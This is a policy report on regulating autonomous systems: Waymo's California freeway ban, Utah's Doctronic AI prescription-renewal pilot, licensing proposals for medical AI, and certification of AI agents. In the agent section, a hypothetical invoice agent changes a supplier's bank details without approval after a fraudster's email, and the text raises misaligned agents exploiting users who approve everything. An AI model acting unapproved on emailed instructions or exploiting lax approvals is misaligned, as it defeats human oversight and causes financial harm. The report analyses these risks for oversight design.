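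Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, reported that the state will also fine companies whose cars obstruct emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave within two minutes if officials close off an emergency area electronically.

British ministers will have a more direct power to fine the self-driving entity if one of its cars does something that would be an offense for a human driver. They won't have to prove what anyone was thinking, which avoids the question of whether software can be careless.

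Under its 2026 rules, the DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours, road types or weather conditions without taking away its permit. On November 11, it used this power to bar Waymo from all California freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that three Waymo cars had driven into a closed section of Route 101 on November 5, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reported that the DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety", though Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

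The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets. In 2023 the DMV would have had to choose between suspending the entire fleet and asking Waymo to stop freeway rides voluntarily.

### A driving test for the software, or data from the fleet

Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that a robotaxi can be safer than human drivers. In peer-reviewed research that *Automated vehicles* cites, the company's researchers studied 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel, up to January 2025, and found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 92 percent, and crashes that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were down 82 percent. Another study compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 88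 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury.

Both studies use data from Waymo, and they mainly compare its cars with ordinary drivers, not with the careful and competent drivers in the British standard. But the differences are so large that Waymo's cars would probably still outperform a somewhat better human driver. Insurance claims are hard for a company to hide, because the other party usually wants to be paid.

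Waymo's 56.7 million miles are too few to show whether its cars have a lower death rate than the national average. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Even if Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound on their death rate would be about 5.3 per 100 million miles, more than four times the national rate. It would take 250 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to 1.2. Raw crash counts are even less informative because they don't account for miles driven. The California State Assembly says companies reported 927 self-driving car crashes to NHTSA in the 12 months before June 2026, but without the mileage nobody can tell whether that is many or few.

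Crash statistics also miss faults that have not yet hurt anyone. The cars on Route 101 hit nothing, so their mistake would not appear in a table of injuries, and Waymo's record would look just as good until a car making the same mistake hit a road crew. Data on near misses and rule violations would have revealed the problem earlier, which is a good argument for the police notices and for reports of cars getting stuck.

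A driving test could check for such faults before the public encounters them. Sivak and Schoettle proposed one for American cars in 2015, and Britain has since moved towards one. The British agencies that examine drivers and approve vehicles have together adapted the driving examiners' assessment framework for self-driving cars. The government will use it first for pilot services and expects it to support authorization later. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering judging automated lane keeping against a driver good enough to be admitted to training as a driving examiner.

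An outsider runs a test, whereas a company writes its own safety case and collects most of its own fleet data. Cruise showed how badly relying on the company can fail. A test is also quick enough to repeat after a software update. But it samples very little driving, and software may lack abilities that examiners take for granted in people. For example, the software might stop for one ambulance but miss another painted a different color. A developer that knows the route can also tune the software to pass.

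A driving test is better for rejecting software than for approving it. If a car fails to stop for a school bus, the regulator should keep it off the road, however strong its safety case is. Passing proves little about how the car will handle rare situations. For those, the regulator needs the developer's argument for why the car will handle them, then fleet data to find out where that argument was wrong.

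The DMV is asking Waymo for something between a test and a safety case. It wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it reopens the freeways to them. A demonstration at the Burlingame closure would not be enough, because Waymo has had plenty of time to study it. The DMV also found that earlier corrections had not kept the cars out of construction zones. A better test would use closures Waymo's engineers have never seen, with the cones, signs and lights arranged in the many slightly different ways road crews use.

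## Medical AI: clearing the software, licensing it as a practitioner or licensing the company

British driving examiners are adapting their test for self-driving cars, and some American doctors and lawyers want a similar approach to medical AI, which would have to pass board exams and complete a supervised residency before getting a license to practice. A rival proposal would license the company that runs the AI. Utah has let an AI system from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions since January 2026 without licensing either the AI or the company, by promising not to enforce some of the state's licensing laws.

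### Devices, clinicians and hospitals

In the United States, the federal government regulates medical technology and the states regulate the people who practice medicine, as the Associated Press (2026) explains in a report on the Utah program.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the machine. A company that wants to sell a medical device, which can be software, tells the agency what the device is for. The FDA clears most moderate-risk devices if they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It requires stronger evidence, usually from clinical trials, for the riskiest devices.

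A state board licenses each doctor after an accredited degree, national exams and supervised training. A hospital then decides which procedures the doctor may perform there. These permissions, called privileges, are much narrower than the license. A surgeon licensed to practice medicine anywhere in the state might have privileges for a dozen operations at one hospital. The hospital can see the surgeon's results and, if they are bad, suspend the privileges.

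None of these credentials fits a general-purpose AI model well. Device rules work best for a product with one manufacturer and a narrow task, such as classifying lung lesions, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. A chatbot can discuss a scan, suggest a diagnosis and recommend a drug in one conversation. One company may have built the underlying model, another fine-tuned it and a third supplied the plug-ins, so it is unclear which should answer to the regulator.

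State boards can't license a chatbot as a doctor because the law reserves those licenses for people. Suspending a chatbot would also be harder than suspending a doctor, since the same model might be in use under several other brand names. Clinical privileges depend on a hospital, and no hospital committee checks the software when someone renews a prescription on a phone at home.

In 2016 Congress exempted from device regulation some software that only advises clinicians, provided that they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption relies on the clinician's review, which Utah's pilot is designed to remove in stages.

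### What Utah waived

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it temporarily suspend rules for companies testing AI. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has "draft" in its title, but state officials and Doctronic's chief executive signed it in October 2025.

Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, as long as the AI only renews prescriptions and follows the agreed safety plan. The division also relaxed its telehealth rules. For example, a telehealth provider must normally create a medical record and make it available to the patient, but Doctronic's AI doesn't have to.

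The renewals still name a human prescriber. The division promised not to discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being named on a renewal the AI decided, if the clinician had no direct contact with the patient. This is nearly the reverse of the arrangement for London's robotaxis, where the driver is responsible for the software's mistakes.

The agreement is expressly not an endorsement or approval, and either side can end it at any time. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license". The agreement is closer to an organization license with tight operating limits, because Doctronic holds the permission and cannot transfer it without the state's consent.

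Doctronic had to provide much less evidence than an airline does. Its proposal cited its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. The study is some evidence of medical knowledge, but it didn't test renewals. Bressman thinks Utah should have asked for data on renewals before the launch.

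### What the AI may do

The pilot covers about 190 medicines for long-term use, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and cholesterol. The AI can renew a clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The pilot also excludes injectables and short courses of antibiotics.

*Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article in the physician Azra Bihorac's online publication Nonalgorithmic, describes how Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions. The patient pays $4. The AI checks the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and whether the medicine is still working. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the request to one of Doctronic's doctors. The patient or pharmacist can also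 ask for a doctor.

Physicians' involvement declines over three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | What physicians do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Review each renewal soon afterwards |
| Three | All later ones | Review a random sample |

Accounts differ on how to count the 250. Nonalgorithmic reports 250 requests in each group of medicines, while Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes the first 250 patients overall. Counting by group would be much safer, because a good record with cholesterol drugs is poor evidence of safety with blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding.

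### Who pays if a renewal causes harm

Doctronic is responsible for operating and monitoring its AI and must protect the state's AI office and licensing division from the cost of any claims. The state did not waive patients' right to sue. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, points out in the article that courts have not yet settled who is liable when medical AI causes harm.

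Doctronic's terms of service made the position worse by stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denying that the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capping damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, because Doctronic was exercising the kind of judgment doctors can be sued for.

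The state later told its medical board that updated terms were among the improvements to the pilot. But Nonalgorithmic reports that Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in JAMA Internal Medicine on August 31, still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. They may have read an older version. If they read the current one, a patient would in theory have a right to sue but would find it very hard to use, particularly if Doctronic had not kept a full medical record.

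### The medical board's demand

Utah's medical licensing board learned about the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, because the patient may have developed side effects, started another drug or stopped benefiting from the medicine.

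The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested in a footnote that its members had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing the letter. They offered to share data and consult the board on future pilots.

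Physician review was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it can't justify Phase Three, when most renewals would go out without any review. The state answered that Doctronic would first have to show consistent safety in the earlier phases. The board's concern was therefore about how much evidence the state would require before ending physician review of most renewals.

The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected but not their blood tests, blood pressure or hospital discharge notes. In its May memo, the state's AI office conceded that the missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. The office considered requiring Doctronic to retrieve each patient's record or arrange a free video appointment, but recommended only that the company encourage patients to accept one or the other.

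The office had a reasonable argument about access. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might shut them out. Covering doctors often approve batches of ordinary renewals with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from pharmacy records alone. Going without a medicine is also dangerous, and the memo cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year.

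But the office also argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most. The same memo proposed requiring current lab results before Doctronic could continue renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. If those drugs need blood tests, the list still included medicines for which records matter. The office also proposed dropping flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats whose inclusion some members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had criticized. The state had removed it by July.

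### What 97 percent agreement proves

Patients made 2,317 renewal requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained these figures and the public radio station KUER published them in October. Doctronic reports that its AI agreed with doctors 97 percent of the time and that there were no adverse events. In 13 cases, however, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI and a safety concern was flagged.

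By the rule of three, even a perfect record on so few renewals would leave room for a troubling error rate:

| Evidence | Renewals | 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors, if there were none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase One, counted overall | 250 | 1.2%, or one in 83 |
| Completed by the AI, January to September | Fewer than 600 | At best 0.5%, or one in 200 |
| Phases One and Two together | 1,250 | 0.24%, or about one in 417 |

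If Doctronic renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, an error rate of one in 200 would mean 500 serious errors. The true rate is probably much lower, because most people who ask to renew a blood pressure prescription should get it. But to put the upper bound on the error rate at one in 10,000, Doctronic would need about 30,000 renewals without a serious error. Six hundred renewals across 190 drugs average about three per drug.

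The 13 flagged cases may not have been serious. The state said in the spring that disagreements up to then carried at most "minor-to-moderate risk". The 13 cases would be around 2 percent of those examined if reviewers looked at about 600 renewals, or about 0.6 percent if they looked at all 2,317 requests.

Agreement with doctors is also a weak measure of safety when the right answer is usually yes. If doctors approved 95 percent of eligible requests, software that approved everything would agree with them 95 percent of the time while missing every patient who should have been refused. Doctronic's AI clearly doesn't approve everything, since it completed only about a quarter of requests, and the head of Utah's AI office told the Associated Press that it had been too cautious. But this means the evidence so far comes mainly from easier cases. If Doctronic makes the AI less cautious, it will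 start approving harder ones, and its earlier record will be weak evidence that those approvals are safe.

A reviewing doctor can also make the same mistake as the AI. Suppose a man's kidneys have deteriorated since his last checkup, which only a recent blood test would reveal. He feels fine and has collected his blood pressure pills on time, so the AI renews them. A doctor who sees only the information the AI had may well approve the renewal too, and Doctronic will count that as an agreement.

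The American College of Physicians, which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and students, raised the broader objection in a June letter to the medical board. It wrote that agreement rates do not by themselves establish that the AI is safe to work independently (American College of Physicians, 2026). It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until there was independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, medication errors and wrongly refused renewals. It also warned that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, could inflate the agreement rate.

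The State of Utah's best reply is in its slides for the medical board. *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. No system could be expected to do much better on this measure, and the result suggests that many disagreements are matters of judgment, but the reviewers and the AI could still make the same mistakes.

### Where the pilot stands

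In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, but the company expected to move to full automation soon. The original agreement was due to last 12 months from October 2025. The pilot was still running in November, so the state has presumably extended or replaced that agreement.

Utah has improved its checks since the launch. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, a summary of a commentary by Mello, reported that no independent evaluation was planned. The state has since begun one, and ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing Doctronic's data.

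Utah has also approved more pilots. Legion Health can renew some psychiatric medicines, and *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Nolla and August AI. The state has about 40 further proposals to evaluate. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion must reach more than 98 percent agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent on the next 1,000. Legion could pass the first stage with four disagreements, which would put the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its disagreement rate at about 3.7 percent. Setting a threshold in advance is still a clear improvement, because the company can't decide afterwards that its result was good enough.

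### Licensing the software

Bressman and three colleagues were working on a different approach before Utah signed its agreement with Doctronic. In November 2025, they proposed in JAMA Internal Medicine that regulators license AI much as they license doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Penn LDI describes the proposed stages.

An AI system would first take national board exams in defined skills, such as interpreting a certain type of image. It would then complete a supervised "residency" at accredited health systems. Its license would define its scope of practice by listing the tasks it could perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could grant it narrower privileges and switch it off if local results were poor.

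The developer would rerun updated tests every year and report on the system's performance. A digital licensing board, ideally federal, would investigate complaints and could put a system on probation, demand a patch, or suspend or revoke its license. It would publish a database of disciplined models. The FDA could keep assessing products before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states. Liability would depend on the system's independence, falling on the clinician and institution for riskier tasks under supervision and on the developer for low-risk tasks the AI performed alone.

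Utah's phases look a little like this residency, but Doctronic's own physicians supervise the AI. In an accredited hospital, independent doctors could compare the AI's decisions with full medical records and follow the patients afterwards. They could even run the AI alongside the usual process without acting on its decisions. A hospital group handling 2,000 renewals a week would then accumulate 30,000 comparisons in 15 weeks.

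High marks on a medical exam may not predict good care. An exam question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, whereas a patient may not mention a new drug or know that a symptom matters. Doctronic's 81 percent on diagnosis is therefore weak evidence of whether its AI would notice a reason to refuse a renewal. Human candidates take the same exams, but they also spend years with patients before they can practice alone.

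Bressman and colleagues can reply that this is why they include a residency. The exam only has to screen out weak systems with little effort, and the residency tests the remaining ones in practice. That is a good answer if the residency is long enough to expose rare errors and the accredited centers are willing to fail a product. A hospital that hoped to save money with the AI might be unwilling to fail it.

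An annual exam would miss most of the changes a developer makes to a model during the year. The FDA partly solves this problem for devices by letting a company get advance approval for specified kinds of changes and the tests it will run on them. A licensing board could do the same and require a new exam for any other change, including one that a different company makes to the underlying model.

It is unclear whether this credential should be called a license, because the software would take the exams but any penalty would fall on the developer. The proposal is closer to a machine approval, with the valuable additions of a period of supervised work and continuing checks by the hospitals that use the product. Calling it a license might make the rules easier to understand, but it might also lead patients to expect a doctor's general competence from software that has passed tests in three tasks.

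### Licensing the company

The other proposal would license companies to practice through AI, making them a new kind of health care provider. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that circulates model bills to state legislators, has posted a draft called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. It uses the same license as model legislation from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir.

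The Cicero Institute, a think tank, argues in *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) that states should regulate the service and leave the code to the federal government. A company offering the service would carry malpractice insurance, so patients would have some recourse they lack with an unregulated health app.

Each license would have a class and an autonomy level. Class A covers services that do not rely on FDA approval, Class B covers those with FDA clearance or approval for the use in question, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis. The levels depend on how much the AI does by itself:

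| Level | What the AI does | When the company needs a license |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Gives information, or advises on conditions that are not critical or urgent | Never, though it can apply voluntarily |
| L1 | Gives advice on critical or urgent conditions that substitutes for a clinician's judgment | Always |
| L2 | Acts under the supervision of a clinician who can intervene | Always, except for preventive care without orders for drugs, tests or devices |
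| L3 | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision of each case | Always |

Doctronic would probably have needed a Class A license at L2 for Phase One and L3 for Phase Three. Under ALEC's draft, a new company would normally start with a two-year provisional license. The state could limit the number of patients, the locations or the conditions treated, and require physicians to review a set number of cases. For a full license, the AI would have to perform at least as well as a reasonably careful human clinician in the same field.

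The company would also need a medical director, a named official to deal with the state, malpractice cover comparable to that of human specialists, and a bond of at least $50,000. It would have to plan how to transfer patients' data if it went bankrupt. It could not show advertisements during a consultation or steer patients to an affiliated pharmacy without a good reason, such as a lower price.

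These are sensible duties for a company, and exams for the software would not cover most of them. But other parts of the draft would make the license easy to get and hard to restrict. If the state did not decide on a complete application within 90 days, or 120 in some cases, a company that swore it met the requirements would automatically receive a provisional license lasting up to 90 days. To adopt a rule that materially restricted these companies, officials would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and evidence of a safety risk, which for a new technology may not exist until patients have been hurt.

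The limits on patient numbers also have a large exception. A company could exceed them for patients who live in an area short of health professionals, have several chronic conditions or are terminally ill, if a doctor referred them or confirmed their need. According to Doctronic's application to Utah, all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some places. The exception might help people who have no good alternative, but it would also expose some of the sickest patients to a product still being tested.

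To account for changing models, ALEC would require the company to keep a "Clinical Logic Snapshot", a record of every version of its algorithm, for two years so that inspectors could replay a decision. But the requirement does not apply to parts the company cannot access, such as another developer's language model. In many products, that model would make the decision in question, so inspectors might not be able to replay the part that went wrong.

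Bressman and colleagues would examine the product more carefully, while ALEC's draft has stronger rules for the company behind it. A state could combine the two by requiring the company to hold a license and its AI to pass independent tests. Utah is already considering something close to Bressman and colleagues' model. The long-term options in the state's slides include evaluation by the FDA, a digital residency under state supervision and continuing enforcement by the licensing division.

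### Whether any state has adopted it

No state appears to have enacted the company license by early December 2026. ALEC has posted the text only as a draft, the stage before its members vote. Iowa lawmakers considered a bill based on the Cicero model, but independent physicians opposed it because they wanted a trained human as a safety check, Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported in March. The last recorded action on Idaho's version was its referral to a House committee on March 25, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Medical Services* (2026).

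The Idaho bill also had critics on the right. In *House Bill 945*, an analysis for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) rated it minus six and objected, among other things, that it would create another government board. By contrast, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that several other states, including Maine and Arizona, continued to restrict autonomous clinical decisions in 2026.

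### Whether doctors should judge their competitor

Cicero's director of health policy, Adam Meier, told the Associated Press that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from doctors and other health workers worried about their livelihoods. The 11 members who signed the Utah board's letter did have a conflict of interest, because all were physicians or physician assistants, whose professions earn money partly by doing what Doctronic's AI would do for $4.

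Professional boards have protected their members' income before. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practicing dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a board is not immune from federal antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. ALEC's draft would go much further than supervision, giving the licensing division sole authority over the AI companies and barring other boards from restricting the lawful use of their services. Only four of the nine members of the division's advisory board would have to be licensed clinicians.

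Utah's doctors had a financial interest, but that did not make them wrong. Within weeks of the letter, the state's AI office responded to concerns from board members by proposing to remove one drug and tighten the rules for several others. Doctors are also the most likely to know that a patient on a blood thinner may have developed an ulcer since the last visit.

Having technology specialists oversee medical AI instead of doctors would replace one bias with another. According to the Associated Press, the five people overseeing Utah's pilot were AI specialists, and none was a doctor. The department that houses the AI office announced the pilot as a "groundbreaking partnership", though officials later told the medical board that they did not promote any private company. Under ALEC's draft, the governor could remove advisory board members at any time. Application and renewal fees would eventually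 fund the system, which would give the state some reason to want more licensees.

It would be better for doctors to identify the risks and for people with no stake in the outcome to judge the evidence. Researchers from another state could review the disputed renewals without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had made each decision. It would be hard for a board that wanted to protect its members to dismiss good results from such a test, or for an office that wanted to attract companies to dismiss bad ones.

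### State licenses and federal device law

A state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives regard their AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. But federal law defines a medical device largely by whether it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and some experts told the Associated Press that Doctronic's AI falls under the FDA's jurisdiction. The executives would not say whether they had asked for the agency's permission. The FDA said it had not authorized any AI chatbots, but it has signaled that it will take a hands-off approach, at least under the current administration.

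ALEC's draft calls the AI a professional service to avoid the conflict. It compares Class A services to laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and performs itself. That comparison became stronger in March 2025, when a federal court in Texas ruled that the FDA could not regulate such tests as devices. But trained staff perform and interpret a laboratory's tests, while an L3 service might handle a case without any clinician. A court could reasonably decide that software doing the work alone is a device, whatever the state calls it. The draft does not authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a company could hold a valid state license and still be breaking federal law.

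Prescribing raises a second federal problem, because federal law limits it to practitioners licensed by law. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would count an AI system as such a practitioner if a state statute authorized the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorized the system. The bill went to committee, and the federal restriction was still in place in July 2026.

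The bill would therefore require both FDA authorization of the machine and permission from the state. Utah's agreement might meet the state condition, since the legislature passed a law allowing such waivers, but Doctronic would still need the FDA's authorization. A company with ALEC's Class B license would probably already have that authorization. A Class A company would not, so it could hold its state's highest autonomy level and still not qualify as a prescriber under the bill.

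## Certificates for general-purpose AI agents

Utah could set narrow limits on Doctronic's AI because renewing a prescription is a narrow task. A general-purpose AI agent might book a flight, correct a spreadsheet and answer a supplier's email, and no examiner can list everything people will ask it to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes certifying how much an agent does without its user, whatever the task. An "autonomy certificate" would state the highest level of autonomy at which the agent may work.

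### Five levels, defined by the user's role

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one do a simple job unattended. To show the difference, they imagine one agent at all five levels of autonomy, each time asked to research the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

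| Level | The user's role | What the agent does with the request | How the user can intervene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarizes reports while the user plans and runs the project | Directs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work with the user | Edits the plan or takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking the user which topics to pursue and whether its sources are reliable | Comments and requests changes |
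| 4 | Approver | Works alone, stopping only when it needs something such as a password or a sign-off | Approves or rejects |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report without asking anything | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The user can also be another AI agent, as when a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialist agent.

A regulator can use the level to see where safety might depend on a credited human action. At Level 4, for example, the user's approval may be the only thing that stops a bad payment. But the certificate doesn't show that the user reviews requests well. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will approve everything, and that a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with its user's) could take advantage of this. They also note that an agent that can earn money after one click of approval is about as risky as one that needs no click.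 A low level is therefore weak evidence of safety. An agent with a high level can also be harmless if it works in a closed simulation.

### The developer's case and the outside test

To get a certificate, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and a written "autonomy case" for why the agent will behave at the stated level and no higher. The case is similar to the safety cases that self-driving car companies prepare. The outside body could be a government institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a nonprofit or a company. It would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or send the agent back for more work.

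Feng and colleagues also suggest measuring an agent's level with what they call an assisted evaluation. The examiners choose a pass mark and first let the agent attempt the tasks alone. An agent that reaches the mark is Level 5. Otherwise, a user approves or rejects its proposals, as at Level 4, and becomes more involved in each later round until the agent passes. The least involvement the agent needs to pass determines its level. This could take five rounds, so examiners can save money by starting at the level they expect.

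This evaluation measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, but the certificate is supposed to limit how much the agent does without asking. An agent that never asks permission and often deletes the wrong files would fail when working alone and might pass only with a user correcting it closely, so it would get a low level. In ordinary use, it would still delete files without asking. To enforce a limit on autonomy, examiners would also have to count the times the agent should have consulted its user and didn't.

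### When the agent gains a new tool

An autonomy certificate would cover one configuration, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and surrounding software, in one setting. A change to the configuration or the setting would void the certificate, because it could affect when the agent needs to involve its user. For example, Feng and colleagues note that adding a tool that can alter a database creates new situations where the agent should seek approval. The developer would have to submit the new version with an updated case, though the review could be quicker for a minor change.

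Suppose a company sells an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. The agent has a Level 4 certificate because it asks a bookkeeper to approve each payment. In the certifier's tests it prepared 1,500 payments and asked for approval every time, so by the rule of three the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of skipped approvals is 0.2%.

The developer then adds a tool that lets the agent edit the supplier database, including suppliers' bank account numbers. A fraudster posing as a paper supplier emails new bank details. The agent updates the record without asking, because its instructions require approval only for payments. The next day it asks the bookkeeper to approve $8,000 for the paper supplier. The name and amount are correct, so she approves, and the money goes to the fraudster.

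The agent asked for approval before making the payment, as it had in all 1,500 tests. But the bookkeeper's approval no longer protected the company, because she was approving a name while the agent controlled the account number linked to it. So the old test results were no longer good evidence even about payments, the task they covered.

To renew the certificate, the developer could tell the agent to seek approval for changes to bank details, then test it with genuine and forged notices. If the agent sought approval in all 300 tests, the upper bound on the rate of missed approvals would be 1%. At that rate, a company with 20 such changes a month could still have one unapproved change every five months. It would be safer to make the database reject any new account number entered without the bookkeeper's login, and the certifier could check this without relying on the model's judgment. If the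 new tool could only read the database, the certifier might need to confirm little beyond that restriction.

A deploying organization can easily add a new tool through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, and the developer may not know about it. A useful certificate would need to list the agent's configuration in a form that software can check, so that the certificate lapses as soon as the agent no longer matches it.

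### Tying each agent to someone who can answer for it

Two copies of an agent can have different tools, users and memories. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes attaching certificates to each running copy, which it calls an instance. Aviation regulators similarly issue an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft as well as approving the design.

The proposed certification system would provide a way to make, check and revoke claims about an instance of an AI agent, such as what data it collects, which tools it can use and how much autonomy it may exercise. An agent ID would hold these certificates together. Other agents could then refuse to deal with an agent that lacked certain safeguards, much as web browsers warn people about sites without encryption.

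A separate process, identity binding, would link the agent to a person or company. If an agent made scam phone calls, for instance, investigators could find out who had sent it. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only to authorized parties, or could confirm that a real person was responsible without saying who. But people can strip identifying data from a message and may be able to remove a digital watermark.

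In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments should create a public register of agents. Hadfield borrows an example from Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who imagined telling an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The agent might sign contracts with suppliers, hire people and set prices. A supplier who wasn't paid would need to know whom to sue. Companies already have to register a legal address and someone to receive court papers, and the law could require the same for agents.

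Hadfield would also require anyone dealing with an agent to check its registration, as the A-corp proposal would. Revoking the registration would then effectively disable the agent, since no law-abiding business could deal with it. This should work well for agents that buy supplies or open bank accounts, because the businesses they deal with have records and lawyers. Fraudsters won't register their agents, though, and the rule would do much less to protect a pensioner who gets a phone call from one, because the pensioner won't check.

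Registration also doesn't prove competence. A license plate helps the police find a car's owner but doesn't show that the owner can drive. Hadfield replies that later rules on training or conduct would need a register to operate. Hadfield also thinks the law may eventually let agents own property and be sued in their own names, in which case they would need assets or insurance to pay claims.

Some of the technology already exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists the Agent2Agent Protocol, which lets agents communicate, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which manages agents' identities for companies. NVIDIA has released a platform that confines each agent to an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave. These products can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it.

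Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. Software would check the agent's actions against its legal terms as it worked. Such checks seem practical for a spending limit or a list of permitted suppliers, but they would be much harder for duties such as taking reasonable care, which courts usually judge afterwards, using evidence that nobody had at the time.

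### Certified access to a user's accounts

An agent often has to work inside its user's accounts, such as an airline or shopping account, and the website's operator may want to keep it out. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes a certificate for this one activity. To qualify, an agent would need the user's explicit permission, which the user could withdraw at any time. It would also have to keep auditable records, respect limits on how often it contacts the site, take only the data it needs and meet security requirements. The operator could not turn away a certified agent just because it was automated, but could still block an uncertified one.

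The argument for certification uses an economic model of what happens when websites or users have full control over agents' access. If a website can block any agent, it can wait until a developer has spent a year adapting its agent to the site, then demand a large share of the profit. Developers who expect this will invest less. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, developers have too little reason to invest in safety, because some of the harm falls on the website and its other customers. Certification gives developers secure access in return for taking precautions.

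In Zhang and Xu's simulations, certification wasted less value than either alternative. The numbers are illustrative, so the simulations show that the argument is coherent but not how large the benefit would be. Zhang and Xu also accept that website control may be better where privacy or identity protection matters most, and that user control may be better where most of the value comes from the agent and the user's own work.

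This certificate would be easier to test for than a general one. An examiner could withdraw the user's permission halfway through a task and see whether the agent stopped, or count its requests per minute. Passing these tests would still be little evidence that the agent does its tasks correctly, such as booking the right flight.

### How much models differ

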